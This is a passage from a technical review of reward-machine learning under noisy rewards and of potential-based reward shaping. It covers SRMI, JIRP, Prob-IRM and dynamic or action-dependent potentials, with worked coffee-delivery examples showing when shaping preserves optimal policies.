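To separate noise from structure, their algorithm, SRMI, uses a tolerance ε, equal to half the width of the widest reward distribution. The learner has to know this number in advance, perhaps from a sensor's specifications. A machine fits a trace if every observed reward lies within ε of the average for that transition. If a reward falls outside this range, the trace is a counterexample, and there are two ways to deal with it:

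- For a Type 1 counterexample, SRMI keeps the states and transitions and shifts the averages until the machine fits all stored counterexamples again.
- For a Type 2 counterexample, no shift of the averages is enough. SRMI then uses a constraint solver to find the smallest new machine that fits, as JIRP does.

Suppose a delivery in the invented building earns between 0.5 and 1.5, so that ε is 0.5. If the machine's average for deliveries is 0.8 and a delivery earns 1.4, SRMI can raise the average to 1. But a machine with only one state treats every arrival at the office alike. Arriving without coffee earns 0, and no average is within 0.5 of both 0 and 1.4. This is a Type 2 counterexample, so SRMI has to add a state for having coffee.

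After either kind of revision, SRMI re-estimates the mean reward of each transition from all the traces it has recorded, except those that don't fit the new machine. Its estimate is the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards, which is correct on average if the noise is symmetric. For asymmetric noise, it keeps a second copy of the machine that uses ordinary means and trains the agent on that copy.

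Corazza and colleagues prove that, in the limit, SRMI converges to a machine with the correct averages and the policy converges to an optimal one. As in JIRP's proof, the machine's structure eventually stops changing, and more data then brings the averages to their correct values. The proof requires continued exploration and the same exponential episode length as JIRP's.

It also assumes that two noisy reward distributions have the same average if both fit into one interval of width 2ε. Uniform rewards between 0 and 1 and uniform rewards between 0.1 and 0.2 violate this assumption, because the second range lies inside the first but the averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

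In the delivery task, this assumption fails if the reward for a delivery can be anything between 0 and 2. The tolerance is then 1, and the reward of 0 for arriving without coffee is within 1 of the average delivery reward. A one-state machine that outputs an average of 1 for every arrival at the office therefore fits every possible trace, so further experience cannot produce a counterexample. This machine has spurious acceptance and does not track whether the agent has coffee.

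Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with JIRP and with a simpler method that replays each counterexample's trajectory several times, averages the rewards and passes the averages to JIRP's inference method. In the mining task, with 20 replays per counterexample, the simpler method learned more slowly than SRMI. JIRP timed out while trying to infer ever larger machines.

The second task was a farming cycle in which the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell while the field's state changes at random. The agent rarely sees the same trajectory twice, so the replay method stalled while trying to collect even five samples. JIRP timed out again, and only SRMI learned the optimal policy. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise from the two tasks, all three methods performed equally well.

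## Shaping rewards from a fixed machine that is wrong

A machine learned from noisy or incomplete traces may keep some of its errors permanently. If the environment provides the task reward and the machine supplies only the potential Φ in the shaping reward F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), those errors leave the optimal policies unchanged, but only under conditions that are easy to violate.

### From a machine to a potential

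Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine itself, using a standard method called value iteration. They treat the automaton as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any label at every step. Each machine state starts with a value v of 0, and the algorithm repeats the update

v(u) ← max over labels σ of [r(u, σ) + γ v(u′)]

until nothing changes. Here r(u, σ) is the reward for reading σ in state u, and u′ is the next state. For the correct coffee machine with γ = 0.9, u₁ gets a value of 1, because the label {office} earns 1 there. The initial state u₀ gets 0.9, because it is one label away from u₁. Terminal states keep a value of 0.

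The calculation knows nothing about distances, and it assumes that the agent always picks the best label. This determines which of the machine's errors reach the potential:

| Machine | v, first state | v, second state | Effect on the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 1 | – |
| Missing failure transition | 0.9 | 1 | None |
| Reversed order | 0.9 | 1 | The higher value now belongs to "has been to the office" |
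| Spurious acceptance at the office | 1 | 1 | Having coffee makes no difference |
| Missing progress transition | 0 | 1 | The agent never reaches the second state, so it gets no shaping reward |
| Reward of 5 for breaking the decoration | 5 | 5 | Having coffee makes no difference, and the values exceed any true reward |

The missing failure transition has no effect because value iteration never chooses to fail.

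Published methods differ in the sign they give the potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues set Φ = −v. On the correct machine, the agent then gets 0.09 for every step without coffee, 0.1 for every step with it, and 0 for the pickup itself. They intend the higher rate as an incentive to fetch the coffee, but it exactly offsets the 0.09 the agent gives up by picking up the coffee instead of standing still. The agent gets 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, because every terminal state has a potential of 0.

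In *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) use a positive potential that grows with each completed step of a plan, so the agent receives a small penalty for waiting. Balakrishnan and colleagues use an estimated distance to acceptance as the potential, and it falls to 0 at the goal. A distance needs a minus sign in the formula to reward the agent for getting closer. The invariance theorem holds for either sign, but the sign affects how fast the agent learns.

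### The telescoping sum

Take any route through the product states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, and let rᵢ be the true reward for the step that leaves sᵢ. The shaped return is

Σ γ^i [rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)], for i from 0 to N − 1.

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice. The step that enters sᵢ adds γ^i Φ(sᵢ), and the step that leaves it subtracts the same amount. After these cancel, we have

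shaped return = true return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, the shaped return of every route equals its true return minus Φ(s₀). Φ(s₀) is fixed before the first action, so the agent can't influence it. Averaging over chance events gives the same result for policies, so shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the shaped reward can't be hacked. If an episode never ends, the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

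Now apply this to the reversed-order machine in the delivery task, which waits for the office first and the coffee second. Let Φ be 0.5 in its middle state and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that the environment pays 1 for a real delivery and decides when the episode ends, and that the agent can see whether it is carrying coffee. An agent that follows the machine's advice walks to the office, then to the coffee machine, then back to the office, and delivers on step 15:

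| Step | Shaping reward per step | Total, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (reaches the office) | 0.45 | 0.3645 |
| 4–8 | −0.05 | −0.1493 |
| 9 (reaches the coffee) | −0.5 | −0.2152 |
| 10–15 | 0 | 0 |

The agent gains about 0.36 on step 3 and loses all of it by step 9, so its shaped return is 0.229, the same as its true return. The direct delivery on step 10 involves no shaping rewards and still returns 0.387, so it remains the best policy. Staying in the middle state forever doesn't help either, because the penalties of 0.05 per step also add up to 0.3645.

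A flat bonus of 0.45 for the same visit to the office would have made the detour worth 0.593. Potential-based shaping is the only form of added reward that is safe without knowing more about how the environment works. Ng and colleagues proved that any other form can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

The γ in the formula also has to be the agent's own discount factor. If a programmer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, the agent gains 0.405 on step 3 and loses only 0.215 on step 9. The detour is then worth 0.419, more than the direct delivery, so the agent learns to go to the office first.

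### Where the episode ends

The leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) disappears only if the potential is 0 at the end of the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what can happen otherwise. From one state, the agent can enter either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Shaping subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves from both rewards, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Without it, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the terminal state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

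Grześ earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step. That only moves the problem back one state, because γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) is then left over instead. With discounting, giving every final state the same non-zero potential isn't enough either, because the leftover term still depends on when the episode ends.

A faulty machine makes this mistake easier to make. One example is the machine with the missing failure transition, used with the positive potential Φ = v. Breaking the decoration ends the episode in the environment, but the machine stays in its current state, which has a potential of 0.9 or 1. If the program reads the final potential from the machine, the leftover for breaking the decoration is 0.531, whether the agent gets there through the office in 5 steps or with coffee in 6. A delivery is worth 0.387 and has no leftover, so the agent does best by walking straight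 into the decoration. Value iteration gave this machine the same potentials as the correct one, so the harm comes entirely from the potential used when the episode ends.

The remedy is to set the final potential to 0 whenever the environment stops, including at a time limit, whatever state the machine is in. Grześ treats the state in which a program cuts off an episode as terminal for that episode, though the same state can keep its usual potential in an episode that continues. Without this remedy, the shaping term left in the return after a limit of 100 steps would be negligible with γ = 0.9, but 37% of the last potential with γ = 0.99.

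### Conditions that the potential cannot repair

The telescoping sum compares routes the agent can take under the reward it already receives, and a wrong machine can interfere with both the routes and the reward.

In the algorithms that Toro Icarte and colleagues published, an episode ends as soon as either the environment or the machine reaches a terminal state. This is reasonable when the machine is correct. But if a faulty machine enters a terminal state when the agent picks up the coffee, every episode that gets that far ends before the delivery. Every policy then has a true return of 0, whatever potential is used for shaping.

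Spurious acceptance at the office is safer when the environment rewards the delivery, because the agent can still fetch the coffee first and deliver it for a discounted reward of 0.387. But if the environment instead gives a reward of −1 for every step until the delivery, the agent goes straight to the office. Delivering the coffee takes ten steps, for a discounted return of −6.51, while ending the episode at the office on step 3 gives −2.71. When a machine is only meant as advice, its terminal states shouldn't end the episode.

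Shaping preserves the optimal policy for whatever base reward it is added to, so if the reversed machine also supplies the base reward, shaping preserves a policy that never delivers the coffee. A designer who has no separate environment reward therefore gets no protection against errors in the machine, however carefully they handle the potential.

The agent needs enough memory to follow the best route. In the worked example, it could see whether it had coffee. If its only memory were the reversed machine's state, the best it could do would be the 15-step detour, even though the shaped reward would still rank the direct delivery higher. The agent must also see the machine state that determines Φ. Otherwise, the shaping rewards would still cancel over a whole route, but they would not be Markovian, so Q-learning's convergence proof wouldn't apply.

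### A potential as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, gives another explanation of why a wrong potential is harmless in the long run. It compares two Q-learning agents that have the same experiences and learning rate. One receives shaping rewards and starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a). The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

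Q-learning changes an estimate in proportion to its error, which for the shaped agent is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Grouping each potential with the Q-value of its own state turns this into

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the error of the unshaped agent. The two agents therefore make the same update every time, and their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best or by how much. Both agents behave identically under the usual ways of choosing actions, such as taking the best one with occasional random exploration.

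A fixed potential is a guess about how good each state is, and the agent corrects it with experience. With the reversed machine, the guess is 0.5 for every position once the agent has been to the office. The true value at the office without coffee is only 0.314, because the agent still needs 12 steps to make a delivery.

The equivalence may also explain why the negative potentials of Toro Icarte and colleagues sped up learning in their grid worlds. They started all Q-values at 2, although nothing in the coffee task is worth more than 1. Subtracting v is equivalent to starting them at 1.1 without coffee and 1.0 with it. These values are still high enough to make the agent try everything, but the agent has much less to unlearn. On this reading, the benefit comes largely from correcting an inflated starting value, so we can infer little from it about whether the machine's advice is good.

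Wiewiora's proof covers Q-values stored in a table and fixed potentials. A neural network has no table entries to set directly, so shaping may still be useful there.

### How much a bad potential slows learning

An agent that starts with bad Q-values may take a very long time to correct them. Wiewiora points out that if Q-values start below their true values, finding the goal even once can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values in a deterministic environment, it takes only polynomial time.

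In the delivery task, the reversed machine's potential leads the agent to explore in the wrong direction. If all Q-values start at 0, the 0.45 for reaching the office is usually the first reward the agent finds. It learns to go there first, and from there it may discover the 15-step delivery. The direct route has no shaping rewards along the way, so the agent has to find it through several exploratory moves that its Q-values rank lower. The optimal policy is unchanged, but an agent whose training stops early may never learn it.

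Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the initial Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal value of each state as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. Every optimal step then earns a shaped reward of exactly 0, and every suboptimal step earns a negative reward. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly but took a while to settle, which an offset of 0.01 fixed. Agents whose Q-values started at −1 or 1 hadn't converged after 100,000 steps.

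This happens because the first time the agent tries an action, its estimate of that action's value rises if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init, where Q_init is the starting value, and falls if the reward is smaller. With a starting value of −1, even a mistake can raise the estimate, so the agent repeats whichever action it happened to try first, whereas with a starting value of 1, even the right step lowers the estimate, so the agent has to try every action, often several times.

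Müller and Kudenko solve this by adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. They choose the constant to cancel the starting value and any constant reward per step. In another test, where the potential was based on distance to the goal and agents were rewarded only at the goal, they reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant was right.

The solution worked less reliably when the environment gave a reward of −1 per step. With γ = 0.95, offsetting that penalty requires shifting the nonterminal potentials by about −20. Terminal potentials must stay at 0 to preserve the optimum, so the agent receives a shaping reward of about 20 whenever an episode ends, even if it has merely run out of time. This reward can mislead the agent during training. Some runs got stuck returning to a cell where an earlier episode had been cut off, while others converged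 very quickly.

Müller, Berg and Kudenko tested potentials from plans with the same kinds of errors as reward machines: missing steps, unnecessary steps and steps in an impossible order. They compared a potential that grows linearly with the number of completed plan steps with one that grows by a constant factor, b = 32, with each completed plan step. Each method had ten runs of 500,000 steps, with γ = 0.99.

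| Task and plan | No shaping | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot; the plan doesn't say which key opens which door | 40% of runs solve it reliably | Solves it reliably by the end | Solves it reliably, and sooner |
| Same task, with ten useless steps added to the plan | As above, since it uses no plan | Never succeeds | Best of all methods tested |
| Minecraft-like task; early steps in an impossible order | Never succeeds | One run succeeds, unreliably, at the end | All ten runs solve it after 150,000 steps |

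In the second row, the agents with a wrong potential did worse than those with none. In theory the agents with the linear potential would eventually have found the optimal policy, but none succeeded in any evaluation during training.

Müller and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for waiting, which is proportional to the potential. After the agent completes a plan step, these penalties add up until they cancel the reward it just received. With the linear potential, this takes about 68 time steps after the agent moves from the first plan step to the second, but only about 6 after it moves from the fourteenth to the fifteenth. Progress late in a plan therefore soon results in a net loss, and useless steps at the start make this worse by pushing every subsequent step later in the plan. With the exponential potential, the penalties take about 344 time steps to cancel the reward, wherever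 the agent is in the plan.

Progress earns a positive shaping reward only if b is greater than 1/γ. Value iteration on a simple chain of subgoals produces potentials that grow by a factor of exactly 1/γ, which is why the coffee pickup earned 0. In the household task, Müller and colleagues found that agents with b no greater than 1/γ never solved the task, while larger values gave success rates between 0.8 and 1. Someone who uses Φ = v with a machine should probably make the potential rise more steeply from one state to the next.

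These results somewhat overstate how well reward machines tolerate errors, because the plan tracker let the agent skip steps it couldn't achieve and still receive credit for later ones. An automaton with a missing or impossible transition stays in its current state, and its potential gives no guidance beyond that point. A hierarchical method that learned each plan step as a separate subtask never succeeded on the Minecraft-like task, because it needed at least one workable route through the plan.

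A plan can also be too incomplete to be useful. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked language models to plan for simplified, deterministic versions of short tasks. The plans consistently failed to reach the goal, and shaping rewards based on them were ineffective.

Shaping doesn't always help, even when the machine is correct. Toro Icarte and colleagues used correct machines throughout. In the grid worlds, shaping helped two of their three methods but hurt the hierarchical one, for reasons they couldn't establish. In the water world, where agents learned with neural networks, shaping made all the methods worse when they trained on several tasks at once.

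The most extreme test of bad advice comes from Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They learn a potential from a vision language model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. For a robot arm opening a door, they replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. The agents still learned to earn the true reward even when every judgement was wrong. Agents given mostly wrong judgements tended to do worse than unshaped agents early in training, and clear gains began at 60% accuracy. Oddly, Müller and Kudenko also report that all the shaped agents outperformed the unshaped ones, and suggest that better exploration may be the reason.

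They also tested a method that adds a reward learned from such judgements directly to the true reward. It interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison, whereas the potential-based version outperformed the unshaped agents on all five. These experiments don't isolate the effect of a fixed potential because the agents kept relearning theirs during training.

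## Shaping potentials that change while the agent trains

A potential taken from a learned machine changes whenever the learner revises the machine. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues covers a single fixed potential, so it applies only between revisions. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) extends it to potentials that change over time, provided that when the agent leaves a state, the program subtracts the same potential value it used when the agent entered.

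### Subtracting what was added

Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The steps into and out of a state both use its potential from the time of arrival, so they cancel even if the potential has changed in between. As with a fixed potential, all that remains at the end of an episode is γ^N Φ(s_N, N) − Φ(s₀, 0).

It is easy to write a program that breaks this rule. The obvious implementation keeps one potential function, updates it now and then, and uses the newest version for both terms. Let Φₖ be the version in use on the step that leaves sₖ. The step before added γ^k Φₖ₋₁(sₖ) to the discounted sum, and this step subtracts γ^k Φₖ(sₖ). The sum therefore keeps a leftover of

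Σ γ^k [Φₖ₋₁(sₖ) − Φₖ(sₖ)], for k from 1 to N − 1.

In this example, the delivery task has the correct machine, a discount factor of 0.9, and a potential of 0.5 in the middle state ("has coffee") and 0 elsewhere. Right after the agent picks up the coffee on step 4, the potential of the middle state rises to 0.9.

| Step | Shaping reward, old value subtracted | Shaping reward, newest potential for both terms |
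|---|---|---|
| 4 (picks up the coffee) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 (first step after the change) | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| 6–9, each | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 10 (delivers) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Total, discounted to the start | 0 | −0.262 |

The two versions differ only on step 5, but that difference lowers the agent's return from its true value of 0.387 to 0.125. If the change came at the same point in every episode, the agent could get 0.349 instead of 0.125 by standing still for one step at the start and picking up the coffee after the rise.

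A falling potential has the opposite effect. Suppose the machine has the steps in reverse order, gives "has been to the office" a potential of 0.9, and a correction lowers this to 0.5 after step 4. An agent that went to the office first gains 0.262, so its 15-step detour is worth 0.491, more than the direct delivery. Although the correction was an improvement, the faulty bookkeeping rewards the agent for having followed the wrong order.

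Revising the potential once in mid-episode spoils only that episode, which hardly matters over a long training run. A potential that changes on every step is a bigger problem. Even if no state's potential moves by more than 0.001 per step, the shaping reward that fails to cancel can add up to 0.099 with a discount factor of 0.99. The program can avoid this error by storing the potential it used when the agent arrived in a state and subtracting that stored value on the next step.

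A designer can make the same mistake when fading out a machine's advice. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that multiplying the whole shaping reward by a shrinking weight w does not preserve invariance. The weight has to go inside the potential, which makes the shaping reward γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

### Whether invariance "still holds"

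Müller and Kudenko, whose agents keep relearning their potential during training, cite the 2012 result and write that policy invariance "still holds" when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma's review, from the same year, lists this guarantee as claimed but not independently verified, and attaches several conditions to the theorem:

- Shaping leaves the environment's dynamics and the task reward alone.
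- The program knows each potential at the time it uses it, and pairs the two terms as above.
- In tasks that never end, the potentials stay within fixed bounds. In tasks that end, the final potential does not depend on the last action, and is usually 0.

Bahrpeyma adds that the meaning of the guarantee depends on what changes the potential. If the potential follows a timetable, adding the time to the agent's state is enough. If it depends on a summary with its own fixed update rules, such as a belief, the state has to include that summary. A potential may also depend on the learner's value estimates, stored experience or current policy. The shaped problem is then Markovian only if the state includes those parts of the learner, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance for the original problem on that basis. This group includes potentials learned from images the agent has collected and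 potentials from a machine inferred from the agent's own counterexamples.

This warning is right about learning, but the shaping terms cancel more reliably than it suggests. With correct pairing, the shaped return from any point in an episode equals the true return from that point minus a number the program has already added. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the potential to change, even if the agent's own actions triggered a revision. The agent therefore can't gain by manipulating a potential that depends only on states.

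While the potential is changing, the same step from the same product state yields different rewards at different times, so Q-learning's usual convergence proof doesn't apply until the potential settles. "Still holds" is therefore a fair description of how complete routes rank, but it is too strong a claim about the policy a learner will end up with.

Müller and Kudenko's algorithm also relies on a different argument from the one they cite. After each retraining, it recomputes all the stored shaping rewards with the newest potential. Bahrpeyma notes that this is ordinary fixed shaping with the current potential. The agent faces a series of slightly different problems, all with the same optimal policies, and no theorem in the review shows how well a neural network learns from such a series. Müller and Kudenko do meet the other conditions. They keep the potential between 0 and 0.9 and set it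 to 0 in terminal states. Reaching the goal is worth 1, so the shaped reward for reaching it stays positive.

### When the machine itself changes

Revising a reward machine can change more than the potential. In the table, the environment supplies the task reward except in the last row.

| What changes | Does invariance hold? | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The potential, in mid-episode | Only if the program subtracts the value it added | Store that value, or revise between episodes |
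| The machine's states | Yes, but the agent's memory may be wrong | Run the episode's labels through the new machine |
| Stored transitions | No, while old and new shaping rewards are mixed | Recompute them, or empty the store |
| Learned values | Yes, but the agent may act badly until they catch up | Shift, transfer or reset them |
| The base reward, if it comes from the machine | Only once revisions stop, and then for the last machine's reward | Use the environment reward instead |

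**Machine states.** A revision can add, remove or renumber states. JIRP's machines never shrink, because any machine that fits a larger set of traces also fits the smaller one, but Prob-IRM's can. Suppose a revision removes the middle state just after the agent enters it on step 4, and the agent continues in a state with a potential of 0. A program that looks up potentials by current state never subtracts the 0.5 it added, so the agent keeps a bonus worth 0.328 when discounted to the start of the episode.

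Renumbering the machine's states can also make the policy choose wrong actions. If state 1 used to mean "has coffee" and now means "episode decided", a policy that receives only the number will still act as if the agent has coffee. Storing the last potential keeps the shaping rewards correct but doesn't fix this. The program has to run all the episode's labels so far through the new machine to find the agent's current state, or wait until the episode ends to switch machines, as JIRP does.

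Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the agent learns from repeatedly. After a revision, each stored step may contain an outdated machine state and shaping reward. The mixture of old and new entries would be harmless if their proportion were the same for every kind of step, because a weighted average of two potentials is itself a potential. In practice, the proportions differ. For example, an agent may have picked up coffee mostly before a revision and delivered it mostly afterwards.

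Suppose the potential of the middle state has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5. Stored pickups still carry a shaping reward of 0.81, while recent steps that leave the state carry a penalty of only 0.5. In the delivery task, this inflates the value of fetching coffee by 0.262 until the old entries are gone. If the agent can also put the coffee down and pick it up again, each two-step round appears to earn 0.36. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with the same kind of problem. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting a shaping reward each time round.

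Recomputing the shaping rewards solves the problem only if the program replaces both terms. Bahrpeyma notes that updating the arrival term but keeping the old departure term breaks the cancellation again. With a reward machine, the program also has to replace the machine states, which requires stored labels. It doesn't need the whole trace, because one stored step and its label are enough to generate the counterfactual experiences of Toro Icarte and colleagues for the new machine.

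**Learned values.** Under shaping, Q-values settle at the true values minus the potential. After a revision, the old values still contain the old potential. Suppose the agent has learned the delivery task perfectly with a potential of 0.9 in the middle state, and the potential falls to 0.5 between episodes. One step before the coffee machine, going forward is truly worth 0.531, and turning back before trying again is worth 0.430. The next update for going forward combines the new shaping reward with the old value of the middle state, which gives

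0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.590 − 0.9) = 0.171.

The agent now prefers to turn back. It may walk back and forth until the estimates for turning back also fall or exploration corrects the values in the middle state. The agent had been following the optimal policy and has temporarily stopped, even though that policy never changed.

We can remove the error by adding the old potential minus the new one to every Q-value of each state, here 0.4 in the middle state. However, by Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values, the agent then behaves as if the potential had never changed. It keeps everything it has learned but gets no new guidance. Leaving the Q-values alone adds the change in guidance to what the agent has already learned, which can help an agent that has learned little and set back one that has learned a lot. Resetting the Q-values gives the agent the new guidance but discards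 what it has learned.

JIRP copies Q-values between equivalent machine states. The copied values need no adjustment if the shaping potential comes from value iteration on the machine, because value iteration gives equivalent states the same potential. This isn't true of every potential. For example, if the formula includes the number of states in the machine, adding one state changes the potential of all the others.

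When the machine supplies the task reward, each revision can change which policy is best, and no shaping potential can prevent that. Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied such a case, which Bahrpeyma classifies as reward replacement rather than shaping. Their rewards measure progress through an automaton, and the algorithm revises them after a block of episodes if the agent's success rate is below a threshold. They prove that after finitely many revisions, an optimal policy for the current reward makes as much progress on the specified task as the environment allows. This guarantee applies to the task as specified, so it gives no protection if the specification is wrong.

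Once JIRP stops revising its machine, a potential computed from that machine is fixed, and the original theorem applies from then on, as long as no outdated transitions remain in a buffer. Prob-IRM may keep revising its machine indefinitely, so a potential computed from it may never become fixed.

### Prob-IRM's belief-based shaping

Prob-IRM combines shaping with a machine that it revises during training. It gives each machine state u the potential

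Φ(u) = |U| − d(u),

where |U| is the number of machine states and d(u) is the smallest number of transitions from u to the accepting state. The agent has only a belief b over machine states, so the potential is an average, Φ̃(b) = Σ b(u)Φ(u), and the shaping reward is γΦ̃(b′) − Φ̃(b). The belief changes at every step, but the function Φ̃ stays the same until Prob-IRM learns a new machine.

Parac and colleagues give an example using the four-state coffee machine and a discount factor of 0.9. Their machine has a direct transition from the initial state to acceptance, in case coffee and office are in the same cell. The initial state and the "has coffee" state are therefore each one transition from acceptance and have a potential of 3, while the accepting state has a potential of 4. If the agent's belief changes from certainty about the initial state to an even split between "has coffee" and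 acceptance, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

An agent that picks up the coffee, and is certain that it has, earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as for standing still. Without the direct transition, the initial state would have a potential of 2 and the pickup would earn 0.7. On a map where coffee and office never share a cell, the two machines give the same rewards before shaping on every possible trace, but only the machine without the direct transition encourages the agent to fetch the coffee.

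Prob-IRM avoids most of the problems above by revising its machine only between batches of episodes. It collects a batch of complete episodes, updates the policy, and then checks whether it needs a new machine. If it adopts one, it restarts the policy from scratch. The policy learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains on newly collected episodes instead of a replay buffer. Each policy therefore trains with one fixed potential, with no changes mid-episode and no outdated shaping rewards or old values.

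The method is weaker at the end of an episode, because the formula gives the accepting state a positive potential and policy invariance requires 0 there. The rejecting state can't reach acceptance, so its distance is infinite, and in practice Parac and colleagues replace infinity with a large number. Suppose that this number is 100, which gives the rejecting state a potential of −96, and that the program uses these potentials unchanged when an episode ends.

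With the discount factor of 0.99 from their experiments, compare two routes for an agent that is certain of its machine state:

| Route | Return without shaping | Return with the leftover final potential |
|---|---|---|
| Ends on step 10, with a 95% chance of success and 5% of failure | 0.822 | −0.082 |
| Always succeeds, on step 100 | 0.370 | 1.834 |

The shaping reward left over from a nonzero final potential reverses the ranking of policies, and the agent becomes far too cautious. Setting the final potential to 0 would prevent this, but the base reward would still come from the learned machine.

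In an ablation on the coffee task, Parac and colleagues trained Prob-IRM with and without shaping. Both versions reached similar final performance, but the shaped agents converged sooner and achieved slightly higher returns, not counting the shaping rewards. The benefit was similar at every noise level. Prob-IRM needed to learn a machine only once in each case, so the ablation is evidence that shaping from a learned machine helps, but it doesn't show how well shaping would work if the machine were revised often.

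### Potentials that depend on the action

So far, each potential has belonged to a state. Advice often concerns actions instead, such as "from here, go right". Such advice can go into a potential Φ(s, a), with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum still telescopes, but the remainder now includes the potential of the action the agent is about to choose. Shaped values therefore equal Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), which can change which action looks best. In the delivery task, going for coffee first is worth 0.387 from the start and going to the office first is worth 0.229. If Φ is 0 for the first move towards the coffee and −0.2 for the first move towards the office, going to the office first appears to be worth 0.429 and looks better than going for coffee. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

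Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) thought their method, dynamic potential-based advice, got around this. It accepts any reward function as advice, which could include the rewards of a faulty machine, and learns a potential from it while the agent trains. They claimed that the agent can ignore the correction if the potential starts at 0 everywhere.

Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is wrong because the shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential. The initial potential is the right correction only for the first state and action the agent encounters.

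They tested this in a grid of four cells with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that rewarded moves away from it. Across 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while agents that added the current potential back did converge.

With the correction, however, agents given good advice, which rewarded moves towards the goal, learned more slowly than agents without any advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the changing potential. The method learns from the negative of the advice, so good actions get increasingly negative potentials. When the agent adds the latest potential back, it subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards contributed, which discourages the actions that the advice recommends.

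Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values and a separate value function for the advice, and combines the two only when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the agent uses only the Q-values. In the small grid, the agent found the optimal policy despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned slightly faster than an agent without advice. The method also sped up learning in a 20 × 20 grid and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

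The right fading time depends on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best fading time was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone who doesn't know how good their reward machine is can't choose between these in advance, but a poor choice affects only the speed of learning.

### Potentials from the agent's own estimates

Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential, so their method, bootstrapped shaping, needs no machine or adviser. The estimate therefore affects the reward from which the agent learns it. If learning settles, the shaped value still equals the true value minus the potential. Since the potential is the shaped value itself, both must equal half the true value. At the start of the delivery task, that is 0.194 instead of 0.387, and the best action is the same.

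Bahrpeyma writes that Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for values stored in a table and report faster training on Atari games. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks that learn from a replay buffer. For those, Bahrpeyma suggests computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network and updating the potential less often than the value estimates, but presents this as a precaution, not an established solution.

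Other recent work starts with bonuses that are not potentials, mainly rewards for exploring unfamiliar states. In generalized reward matching, which Forbes and colleagues proposed in 2024, the program records every bonus and subtracts it before the episode ends, adjusted for discounting. In the delivery task, a bonus of 0.45 for picking up coffee on step 4 would lead to a deduction of 0.847 on step 10. The deduction depends on the recorded bonus and not on the machine that awarded it, so revising the machine between those steps would do no harm. The method works only in tasks with episodes, and the program must not use information about later actions when it sets the deduction.

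A 2025 method from the same group allows bonuses whose total depends on the agent's actions. It adjusts each bonus using the agent's value estimates, so that the bonuses can't make a worse action look better than the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that is hard to explore, the method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. Its guarantee assumes that the training algorithm ends up with a stable policy.

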